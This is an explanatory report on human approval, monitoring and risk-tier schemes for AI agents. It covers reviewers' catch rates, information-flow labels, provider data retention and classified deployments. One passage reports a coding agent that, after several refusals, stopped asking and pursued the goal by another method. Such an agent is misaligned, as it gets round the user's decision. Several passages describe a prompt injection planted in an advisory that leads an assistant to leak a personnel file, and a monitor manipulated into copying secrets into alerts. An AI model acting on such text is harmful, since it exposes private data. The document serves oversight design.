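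The rule determines whether asking is worthwhile, not whether the action should go ahead. If the partner's report again leads the assistant to put the third flaw first in its summary, a reviewer who sees only the email has almost no chance of noticing the leak, so c is close to zero and asking achieves almost nothing. The expected loss is still $50 per email, so the team should block the email or have the assistant write it without the report.

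Each approval request may also make a person less likely to catch a bad action in the next one. If the requests caused the testers' catch rate to fall from 17% to 5%, 50 trivial requests would reduce the value of asking about a permanent deletion from $34 to $10. A team that asks for approval of every action could end up with less protection against the worst ones.

### How much approval catches

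Claude Code users approved 97% of requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. Most requests are for harmless commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The test with planted commands is stronger evidence because every tester should have refused them. But the testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check did better.

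Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. These figures rely on a model's grading of the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work.

Adding a person behind the automatic check would have helped very little in the planted-command test, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if the reviewers are more careful than the testers were.

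Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about quality rather than safety. But reading one plan at least gives a person a chance to notice a step such as deleting accounts, before dozens of separate requests have made them less attentive.

### What people can tell from a request

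In October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, published a study of how software practitioners handle these requests. They interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107:

- 47.7% reported reading requests carefully.
- 33.6% skimmed them.
- 20.6% approved them by default.
- 31.8% checked which file the request named.
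- 33.6% had become less careful over time.

Participants described their own behaviour and may pay less attention than they reported. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may also over-represent people with strong views on agents.

The practitioners judged requests partly by the factors in the rule. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and interviewees cared whether they could reverse a deletion. They also considered how sensitive the data was. Nearly all were more willing to allow read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent read sensitive data, which would include something like the personnel file.

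An approval request may not contain enough information for a person to make a good decision. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something they didn't expect. The same person refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued using a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method stayed within the limits they had tried to set. A refusal can mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users say which they mean. They also suggest that each request show whether the action can be reversed, and how.

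Other interviewees approved requests because they had a deadline or had already seen many like them. Software that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat these as preferences. Anthropic found a related fault in its automatic check, which sometimes treated a user's approval of one action as permission for another. In most of the missed cases the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

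### Letting users write the rules in advance

Users could instead decide once, before the agent starts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. They included reading bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

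One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model had judged doubtful. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Every request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
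|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for excessive actions that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because 114 of the 140 told the agent to ask the user, who usually approved. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

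The model that reviewed actions for the second group flagged all seven excessive ones, but users still approved nearly half of them. Better detection would not have helped unless the software had also blocked actions.

The results for private information are the most relevant to the personnel file. None of the tasks required the assistant to read private information, so "never" would have blocked only excessive actions. The participants didn't know this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant asked those 23 for permission to read their private messages, 17 agreed. In 56 cases, participants also had to decide on something they had said before the task that the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24.

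The participants had no real money or data at risk, which may have made them more relaxed. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar in the original random sample. The difference between the rule-writing and model-reviewed groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. It is unclear from the data why people who had written rules approved more requests. These people felt about as much in control as the other groups, so a company can't use user satisfaction to judge whether its approval system works.

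Rules that approve actions in advance can be too broad. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. Anthropic's automatic mode now ignores these rules. A narrower rule, such as allowing emails to one regular recipient, would approve some actions in advance without allowing so many others.

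### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and intervene when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, since someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt.

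This works well for a long coding task, where the user can notice a mistake and tell the agent to undo it, but poorly for an email, which the agent sends in a single step. By the time Ana sees that the client's summary quotes the partner's report, the agent has already sent it.

Some products therefore require closer supervision on particular sites. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and refused some high-risk tasks altogether. On sensitive sites such as email and financial services, its "watch mode" required the user to supervise actively. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025 and no longer sells it separately.

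Watch mode bases oversight on which site the agent is on. Software can easily check a web address, and an inbox usually contains both private data and a way to send it out. But the agent gets the same supervision whether it is reading a newsletter or emailing someone's salary. Continuous watching also takes much longer than nine seconds, which removes most of the benefit of delegating the task.

### Asking only when labels can't settle the matter

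Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, use information-flow control to decide when to ask. The system works like this before each step:

1. A screener works out which parts of the context window the next step depends on. It is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much each piece of input affects the output.
2. The software joins the labels of those parts.
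3. It hides everything with a more restrictive label than the result.
4. The agent's model chooses a tool call using only the text that remains.
5. If the tool's policy accepts the joined label, the call runs without a request. Otherwise the user decides.

Suppose the assistant has read the advisory and the personnel file, and a team member asks for the client's summary. The screener should find that the summary depends only on the advisory, so the software hides the personnel file. If the policy allows untrusted text in an email to the client, the assistant sends it without asking. If the screener wrongly selects the personnel file too, the joined label doesn't allow the client to read the result, and the user gets an unnecessary approval request. If it wrongly leaves out a document the task needs, the model has to work without it. Either mistake makes the agent less useful, but if the labels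 and policies are correct, neither releases the personnel file without approval.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether RTBAS asked at the right times with 37 invented tasks involving shopping, payments and flights.

| Method | Asked unnecessarily | Failed to ask when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 29.7% | 0% |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0% | 51.4% |
| RTBAS with a model as screener | 8.1% | 10.8% |
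| RTBAS with attention scores | 16.2% | 10.8% |

The results cover only 37 tasks, and the two versions of RTBAS differ by three. Failing to ask also doesn't necessarily cause a leak. The method that never asks hides all private data, so it can't leak any, but it also can't book a flight that requires a card number.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policies. With attacks present, the agent completed about 1% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent when a model did the screening, and about 3% fewer when attention scores were used. Without attacks, it completed 10% and 7.4% fewer, respectively. These tests had no simulated user, so the software skipped any call that needed approval. A real user could have approved some of those calls, allowing the agent to complete more tasks. Screening also roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks.

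When RTBAS asks for approval, its labels can help the user decide by listing the kinds of private data involved. For example, someone might be willing to give an airline a card number but not a social security number. The list exactly matched the researchers' own 57–70% of the time, depending on the screener, so users couldn't always rely on it.

Labels help estimate p, the chance of harm, but only for harm from untrusted text or a leak, and they don't help estimate L. If a trusted user asks the assistant to "clean up old accounts" and it chooses the wrong ones, every label may be in order, and RTBAS could allow a permanent deletion without requesting approval. The team would still need a separate rule for actions that are hard to undo.

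### Should approval relax as an agent proves reliable?

Scientists, AI companies and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety, and the meeting's report set out ten principles for managing agents. Because nobody can approve every action in a long task, the principle on human oversight calls for people to make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. An agent does not get autonomy by default, but its operators can relax the approval requirements as it proves reliable.

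In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they supervised an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. Relaxing supervision in this way also fits the approval rule, because a good record is evidence that p is low.

The objection is that a record of harmless tasks is weak evidence about rare and costly ones. If an agent has done something n times without a failure, a standard approximation puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at 3/n. For the permanent deletion in the table, the loss is $20,000, the reviewer catches 13.6% of bad requests and asking costs $1, so the rule stops requiring a request when the failure rate p falls below about 1 in 2,700. The assistant would need roughly 8,200 permanent deletions without a mistake to show this from its record alone.

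An agent would take a long time to build up such a record. Good summaries of public advisories wouldn't count toward it, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, the assistant would have to take about a million actions to reach 8,200 irreversible ones, and not all of those would be deletions.

The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Attackers deliberately create cases that don't, and an agent that has never encountered a prompt injection has no record of resisting one. The past record is also weaker evidence once the model has been replaced. A record of actions that people approved may be wrong too, because reviewers accept most of the bad ones.

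The security team can still relax approval for some actions. It could soon stop reviewing searches and drafts, which are frequent and easy to correct, but keep reviewing permanent deletions however well the searches have gone. The team would have to keep a separate record of the assistant's work for each kind of action and each level of data, so that good work with the advisory doesn't lead to looser approval for the personnel file.

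Changing the action can help more than changing who approves it. If the company kept deleted accounts for 30 days, the expected loss in the example would fall from $200 to $2 per deletion, a bigger reduction than Anthropic's testers or its automatic check could achieve. For actions that are already reversible, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel, and a way to undo the action afterwards. Neither measure helps once a salary has been emailed to the wrong person. The team has to stop that email before it is sent, and a reviewer is a poor final check because they may miss most bad requests.

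## Who may watch an agent that handles secret data?

A person who approves the assistant's emails has to read them. If a colleague reviews Ben's message to the mortgage lender, the colleague learns the employee's salary. Logs and monitoring models can expose more because they can receive everything in the context window. If that includes the personnel file, each of them extends access to a file that only Ana and Ben may read.

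Suppose an instruction planted in the advisory makes the assistant attach the personnel file to the client's email. The client reports it, and the company's incident staff ask for the full session log. The log contains the file, so only Ana and Ben may read it. Neither investigates incidents, and one of them may have been running the session, so the only people allowed to check what happened could be those whose conduct is in question. If the assistant had also opened the file that only Chloe may read, nobody could read the whole log.

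The log is secret, and it is also untrusted because it contains the planted instruction. A monitoring model that reads the log might follow that instruction. If the model can send free-text alerts to a wider group, an attacker could try to make it copy the file into an alert.

### Watching with less information

The company could give its investigators something less than the full log. For the attached file, the options compare like this:

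| Record | Who could read it | Does it show the leak? | Does it show the planted instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Ana, Ben and anyone the company adds | Yes | Yes |
| Log with the file's text removed | Incident staff, if the redaction is complete | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls and labels only | Incident staff | Yes | No, but it identifies the page |
| Alert category and severity | Whoever receives alerts | Only that something went wrong | No |

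Letting an investigator read the file keeps all the evidence, but one more person then knows what is in it. Getting clearance for government secrets is also slow. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). People who already have clearance for a system's data often work for the organisation they would be checking.

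A monitoring model can run inside the same protected system as the agent, so no new person sees the text unless an alert leads someone to look. But the alert is derived from secret data, so it carries the same label as that data until someone authorises its release. Limiting alerts to fixed categories makes release safer, but a series of alerts can still reveal an exact salary, just as a series of yes-or-no answers can. An attacker who used the agent to leak a salary this way would set off several alerts.

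Redaction depends on finding every secret, and software that searches for known values can miss reworded ones. A summary written by a model is no safer by default, because it inherits the sensitivity label of everything the model read. Redaction can also remove evidence that an investigator needs, such as the partner's report, which would help show whether that report influenced the order of the flaws in the client's summary.

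A record of tool calls and labels leaves out the text but can still reveal secrets. Someone who reads that Ben's assistant opened a particular employee's file and then emailed a mortgage lender can infer that the employee is probably buying a house. The company would have to restrict access to this record too, though more people than Ana and Ben could see it.

Automatic checks on labels add no human reader, and a correct check would have blocked the attachment. But they miss wrong labels and misunderstood requests. When a check blocks something legitimate, a person still has to look at the content to decide whether to make an exception.

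### Monitoring by the model's provider

A model provider also wants to know whether customers, or thieves using customers' passwords, are misusing its models. But many businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after processing a request.

Even under a zero-retention agreement, software scans each request as it arrives. Under its ordinary zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are models that flag harmful requests. It may also store the text of requests where the law or an investigation into misuse requires it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because the law requires it to report them.

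Zero retention prevents comparing requests over time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Each variation may look unremarkable alone. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be visible only across many requests.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default required 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one if automated systems flag it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

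Under those terms, the security team's assistant would leave a copy of the personnel file with Anthropic for a month. The reviewers are not on the file's list of readers, so the label, read strictly, would rule out using the model. Reviewers could be more likely to read the partner's report than the personnel file, because a description of how attackers exploit a flaw looks more like misuse than a salary does.

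According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic predicted in its risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the change. Anthropic also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not make the same change.

OpenAI did not follow, and in August it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the text on its own computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff decide whether to enforce its rules based on an alert's category and severity, without seeing any of the text. The customer can investigate using its own records and may share them with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

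A month later Anthropic announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under it, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords, and sends any alerts to the customer. Many of the customers Anthropic consulted wanted their own employees to do the reviewing, because rules already limit who may see material such as privileged legal documents, and their employees have the training and clearance for it.

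Both companies now agree that checking requests one at a time misses serious misuse, and both are moving towards letting the customer hold the text. They differ over who gets the alerts. Alerting the customer works well if an outsider has stolen an employee's password, since the customer wants to know, but if the customer is misusing the model, the alert warns the culprit. OpenAI's design covers that case better, but someone at OpenAI has to judge the customer from only a category and a severity, which makes false alarms hard to recognise.

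Anthropic's new system was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. This option excludes the more restricted Mythos models, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Real-time classifiers still check all traffic sent under it.

### AI on classified networks

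On classified networks, the developer may be unable to see even an alert. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, since March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that a limited monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic also can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The scores are therefore useful only if someone in the government or one of its contractors reads them.

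Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical way to enforce the policy or detect violations directly. Anthropic told an appeals court in a related case that it could influence its models only before deployment (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). Its facilities and personnel had Top Secret clearances by then, so a lack of clearance doesn't explain why it couldn't monitor the models' use. The government and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision.

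In February 2026, OpenAI negotiated a different arrangement with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety software and can update its classifiers. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI argues that this lets it verify independently that nobody is using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

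This is close to the remedy of clearing more reviewers, but OpenAI did not say whether its researchers read prompts or only the classifiers' results. A researcher who sees only the results adds little risk of a leak, but can't tell a classifier's mistake from a real violation.

Google's April agreement reportedly gives the developer less control. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google employees, including senior researchers at its DeepMind laboratory, had asked the company to reject all classified work. They argued in a letter, reported by The Next Web, that Google could not monitor or limit how its models were used on networks cut off from the internet.

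The government's dispute with Anthropic shows why an agency might not want a developer watching. In a March 2026 memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. The government used this warning to justify designating the company a supply chain risk. In August the court ruled the designation unlawful, finding that Anthropic did not have the access the memorandum described and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

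The sabotage claim was disproved because the company can't reach its deployed model, but that also means it can't see how anyone is using the model. OpenAI's arrangement gives up some protection against developer interference in return for better oversight. If its classifiers can block requests, a faulty update could interrupt legitimate work. An agency could reduce this risk by letting the developer receive the classifiers' scores while keeping control of what the software blocks.

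The Claude Gov arrangement may already have ended. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was close to completing the move of its classified AI workloads to other companies' models. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

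### Is another observer worth the risk?

Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for more outside scrutiny of the Pentagon's use of AI. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* permits this for "lawful operational use". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that July, Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received no meaningful details of the safeguards or testing. By the Pentagon's count, its employees had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Mistakes in classified military work could kill people, and secrecy makes those mistakes harder for outsiders to discover. Insiders may also have reasons to hide a failure.

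But each observer adds people and computers through which secrets can escape. A log store is an especially attractive target because it collects what agents have read in many places, and a provider's store may hold secrets from thousands of organisations. Toh and Mullins report a separate objection from Michael, who thinks a single private company should not control the rules and policies of the US military. Giving the company's staff security clearances would not answer that objection, but giving the same access to an inspector who works for Congress might.

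Much of the scrutiny Warren wants would not require anyone new to read an agent's context. The letter asks for contract terms, the safeguards each company agreed to, and an explanation of how the Pentagon checks AI-generated targeting information. The lawsuit has already put the design of Claude Gov's monitoring on the public record without disclosing what anyone typed into it. Such a description can show an outsider that a monitor has no power to intervene, but someone has to test the monitor or read some of the sessions to learn whether it misses violations.

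Whether to let an observer read the content depends on how much it would add. Let n be the number of harmful incidents a year that the observer would prevent and a record of labels and tool calls would not, and L the average loss from each. Let b be the yearly chance of a leak through the observer, and S the loss if that happens. The observer is worth adding when

n × L > b × S

Suppose reading full logs would prevent one extra $50,000 leak every two years, and a breach of the log store would cost $2 million. Full logs are then worthwhile if the chance of a breach is below 1.25% a year.

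Nobody has published good figures for n. In the closest result, from *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, a monitor that read only selected actions missed ten unsafe runs that a full check caught. The selection was meant to save money rather than protect secrets, so the monitor could still read the text of the actions it selected. A better experiment would plant known violations in agents' sessions and give separate groups of reviewers the full logs, redacted logs, or only the tool calls and labels. Providers could test the value of retention by replaying known attacks to one monitor that sees single requests and another that sees a month of them.

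For b, the useful evidence is how often secrets have leaked through reviewers and log stores compared with the agents themselves. Anthropic could supply part of this from its record of reviewers' access. It could publish how many conversations the reviewers opened and how many of those involved real misuse, without revealing their contents.

The security team could run a small version of the experiment with an invented personnel file, so reviewers would see no real salaries. If incident staff who saw only tool calls and labels traced nearly as many of the planted leaks as staff who saw full logs, the company would have little reason to let more people read the real file.

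## How do published schemes combine data, permissions and stakes?

The security team can base its assistant's rules on schemes that universities, companies and governments have published for deciding how strong an agent's safeguards should be. Most of these schemes consider more than one of data, permissions and stakes, but they combine them differently, so an agent in one scheme's strictest tier may need no approval under another.

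### Sorting agents into tiers

Stanford University classifies its data as low, moderate or high risk, and now classifies AI systems in much the same way. The AI tiers in its *Know Your Risks* also depend on what a system can do, how it influences decisions, how independently it works and whether it deals with outsiders. Staff must classify each system before deploying it and update the classification when its capabilities change.

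| Tier | A system belongs here if it meets any of these criteria | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Serves internal informational purposes only; handles only low-risk data and can only search, retrieve, summarise or cite; has no effect on legal or compliance outcomes and no exposure to outsiders; is easily reversible | Complete a checklist, make users aware of good practice, keep reassessing the system |
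| Moderate | Analyses internal business data; informs internal decisions and uses tools in a limited way within defined workflows, where the data is administrative, high-risk or health data | All the low-tier duties, plus monitoring, accuracy tests, clear limitations, a way to give feedback and a person to escalate problems to. Third-party or unapproved systems need a data risk assessment, and those using administrative data go through a separate deployment process |
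| High | Handles administrative, high-risk or health data, or makes tool calls that affect it; works with some autonomy across the university's main databases without human oversight; can take actions that are irreversible or hard to reverse | All the duties above, plus human oversight, a data risk assessment in every case, an annual review and a tested kill switch. The data's owner must know about the proposed use and any major changes |

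Stanford also puts each system in one of three categories according to where it acts:

- An individual agent works under one person's credentials and mainly for that person. The main risk is that sensitive data leaves the university, so the safeguards include a list of approved tools, a managed login and training in data classification.
- An internal workflow agent works under a department's or service's credentials, often with extra privileges. The main risk is a privileged mistake repeated at scale. It needs narrow permissions, a sandbox, human review and full logs.
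- An external-facing agent deals directly with people outside the university. The main risks are legal and reputational, so it must disclose that it is an AI, filter its output and have a named person on call for incidents.

If the security team treats the personnel file as high-risk data, its assistant meets criteria for both the moderate tier, because it analyses internal data, and the high tier, because it handles the file and can permanently delete accounts. A version that only answered Ana's questions about the file would also meet a criterion for the low tier, because it would serve only internal informational purposes.

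Stanford's page gives no rule for choosing between the tiers. The natural reading is to take the highest, because each tier's duties include those of the tiers below. The word "any" makes sense for the high tier, where one serious danger is enough, but for the low tier it should probably be "all". Taking the highest also seems to conflict with Stanford's listing of budget forecasting models as moderate, since such models presumably handle administrative data, which is enough to make them high.

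The categories are just as hard to apply. The assistant is an individual agent when it runs under Ana's account, an internal workflow agent if the team gives it a shared account, and arguably an external-facing agent when it emails a client. Stanford recommends human approval at every tier for external communications, deletions, spending, publishing and changes to permissions. Ben would therefore have to approve the email to the client even if the assistant had read only the public advisory.

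### Government advice

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK take a stricter position. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A task fails this test if its data is too sensitive or its stakes are too high, so the rule in effect judges each task by its highest factor and applies a single cut-off. The security team could use an agent to summarise the advisory, but not to open the personnel file or delete accounts.

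The agencies nevertheless want several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. These controls still make sense if organisations follow the main advice, because the agencies also worry that an agent approved for a low-risk task will drift into a riskier one. Their examples of actions that need approval, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, are "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress means data leaving the network, which taken literally would include every web search.

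In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described lower-risk uses as a starting point, from which organisations could later expand an agent's autonomy and privileges. This is less restrictive for the security team's assistant than the May wording, which used the word "only".

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats risk as a function of how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The amount of harm depends on factors including the agent's access to sensitive data, the range of actions it can take and how reversible they are. The likelihood depends on factors including the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. Access to external systems affects both, because an agent can leak data to an outside system and can also pick up a prompt injection from one. IMDA doesn't set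 a cut-off and leaves each organisation to decide how much weight to give each factor.

### Grading each action

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends grading an agent's actions individually, because its riskiest permission may have nothing to do with most of its work. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions by itself. It can also take medium-risk actions without approval, but an operator must be told about them. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's explicit approval. AWS also recommends enforcing these tiers at a gateway that the agent's calls must pass through, and setting a timeout so that the agent doesn't wait indefinitely if no reviewer responds.

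Under AWS's tiers, the security team's assistant could search the web freely and delete a restorable account with a notice to an administrator, but it would need approval for a permanent deletion. Email is harder to place because its impact depends on its contents, and AWS bases the tiers on impact and reversibility, not on data. If the team gives the email tool a single tier, the team must either approve every emailed summary of a public advisory or let the partner's report go out unchecked.

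One of IMDA's case studies describes Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

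Dayos puts access requests in the automated group because it considers them low in severity and fully reversible. That may be right for access to a meeting calendar. If an employee requested access to a personnel file, Dayos could revoke it later, but the employee would already have read the file.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a better measure for such cases, an agent's "maximum completed effect", which it defines as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision. For the assistant, that might be emailing the personnel file to a stranger, whatever task it is working on. If Ben has to approve every outgoing email, the worst outcome becomes something else, such as a permanent deletion. OpenAI warns that requiring approval for one route doesn't prevent disclosure through another, so the team would have to check every route.

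### Forbidding a combination

Prompt injection is most dangerous when several conditions hold at once. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. To steal a file, an attacker has to get an instruction to the agent, use the agent to reach the file, and get the file out. Removing any one property prevents the theft. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

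The assistant has all three properties if it can open the advisory, the personnel file and its email program in one session. The team could remove B by having it write the client's summary in a session with no access to internal files. This wouldn't hinder the task, which needs only the advisory. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has partway through a session. The assistant could browse the web first, then lose the ability to send anything outside before it opens the personnel file.

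The properties are all yes-or-no, so the rule is easy to check but crude. It counts both a list of staff birthdays and a personnel file as private data, and both a calendar entry and a bank transfer as changes.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gave similar advice in October 2026. According to *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), the AEPD advises against tasks that combine untrusted content, private data and the ability to act. Hennis points out that a typical inbox assistant combines all three. The AEPD also recommends confirming before an agent sends, shares, deletes or pays for anything, and avoiding the "always allow" option.

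### Turning the factors into a score

Banks rate the financial models they use by how much harm an error could do. In July 2026, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, proposed a similar score for agents:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the worst financial or operational harm a bad output could cause, scored from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, scored from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the total weight of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it only reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The highest possible score is 38. Tier 1, the strictest, starts at 28.5, Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and lower scores are Tier 3.

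The cap stops a harmless agent from scoring highly just because it has many tools. One example agent has 60 read-only tools but scores only 9.2. The number of tools alone can still raise an agent's tier, although Narayanan and Nagaraj say it never can. With I = 5 and A = 4, an agent scores 12 without tools and 16 with 20 read-only internal tools, which moves it from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

The treatment of approval is a bigger problem. If a person approves every action, A is 1 and the score can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so the agent is in Tier 3 however much harm it could do. Tier 1 agents must pass prompt-injection tests before they run, but Tier 3 agents need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. The score lets approval replace much of the testing, even though most people in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command.

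The framework has no separate term for data sensitivity. An assessor could include the harm from a leak in I, but the lowest benchmark for I is an agent that only retrieves information. Narayanan and Nagaraj tried the framework on 17 simulated agents, so there is no evidence yet on whether high-scoring agents cause more harm.

### Three agents under four rules

Suppose the company has three agents:

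- The file reader answers Ana's questions about personnel files and cannot send anything. Ana checks its answers against the files.
- The web researcher reads public pages and can submit forms on any website.
- The ticket agent reads public advisories and the security team's internal notes, and can edit the team's repair tickets.

The table gives each agent invented scores from 1 to 5 for data, permissions and stakes, then combines them.

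| Agent | Data | Permissions | Stakes | Highest | Sum | Product | All three of Meta's properties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | 5 | 1 | 1 | **5** | 7 | 5 | No |
| Web researcher | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **9** | 16 | No |
| Ticket agent | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | **18** | **Yes** |

The file reader ranks first if the company uses each agent's highest factor score, the web researcher if it adds the scores, and the ticket agent if it multiplies them. Meta's rule also singles out the ticket agent, although none of its scores is above 3.

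Rating an agent by the highest of its scores for data, permissions and stakes means that two low scores never offset a high one. However, this method gives an agent with one high score the same rating as an agent with three high scores, and it tends to put most agents in the top tier. Adding the scores suits harms that occur independently, such as a leak and a wrongful deletion, but a low score on one factor can offset a high score on another.

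Multiplying the chance of harm by the size of the loss is right, because a loss that can't happen adds no risk. Multiplying rough scores is much harder to justify. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the web researcher's data score would be 0, and so would the product of its scores, even though the agent was the same. Forbidding a combination works well against an attack that needs every part of it, but does nothing about other kinds of harm.

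The published schemes also give different results for these agents. The table gives Narayanan and Nagaraj's score for the case where I is twice the stakes and nobody reviews individual actions.

| Scheme | File reader | Web researcher | Ticket agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, taking the highest tier | High | High | High, if the notes count as administrative data |
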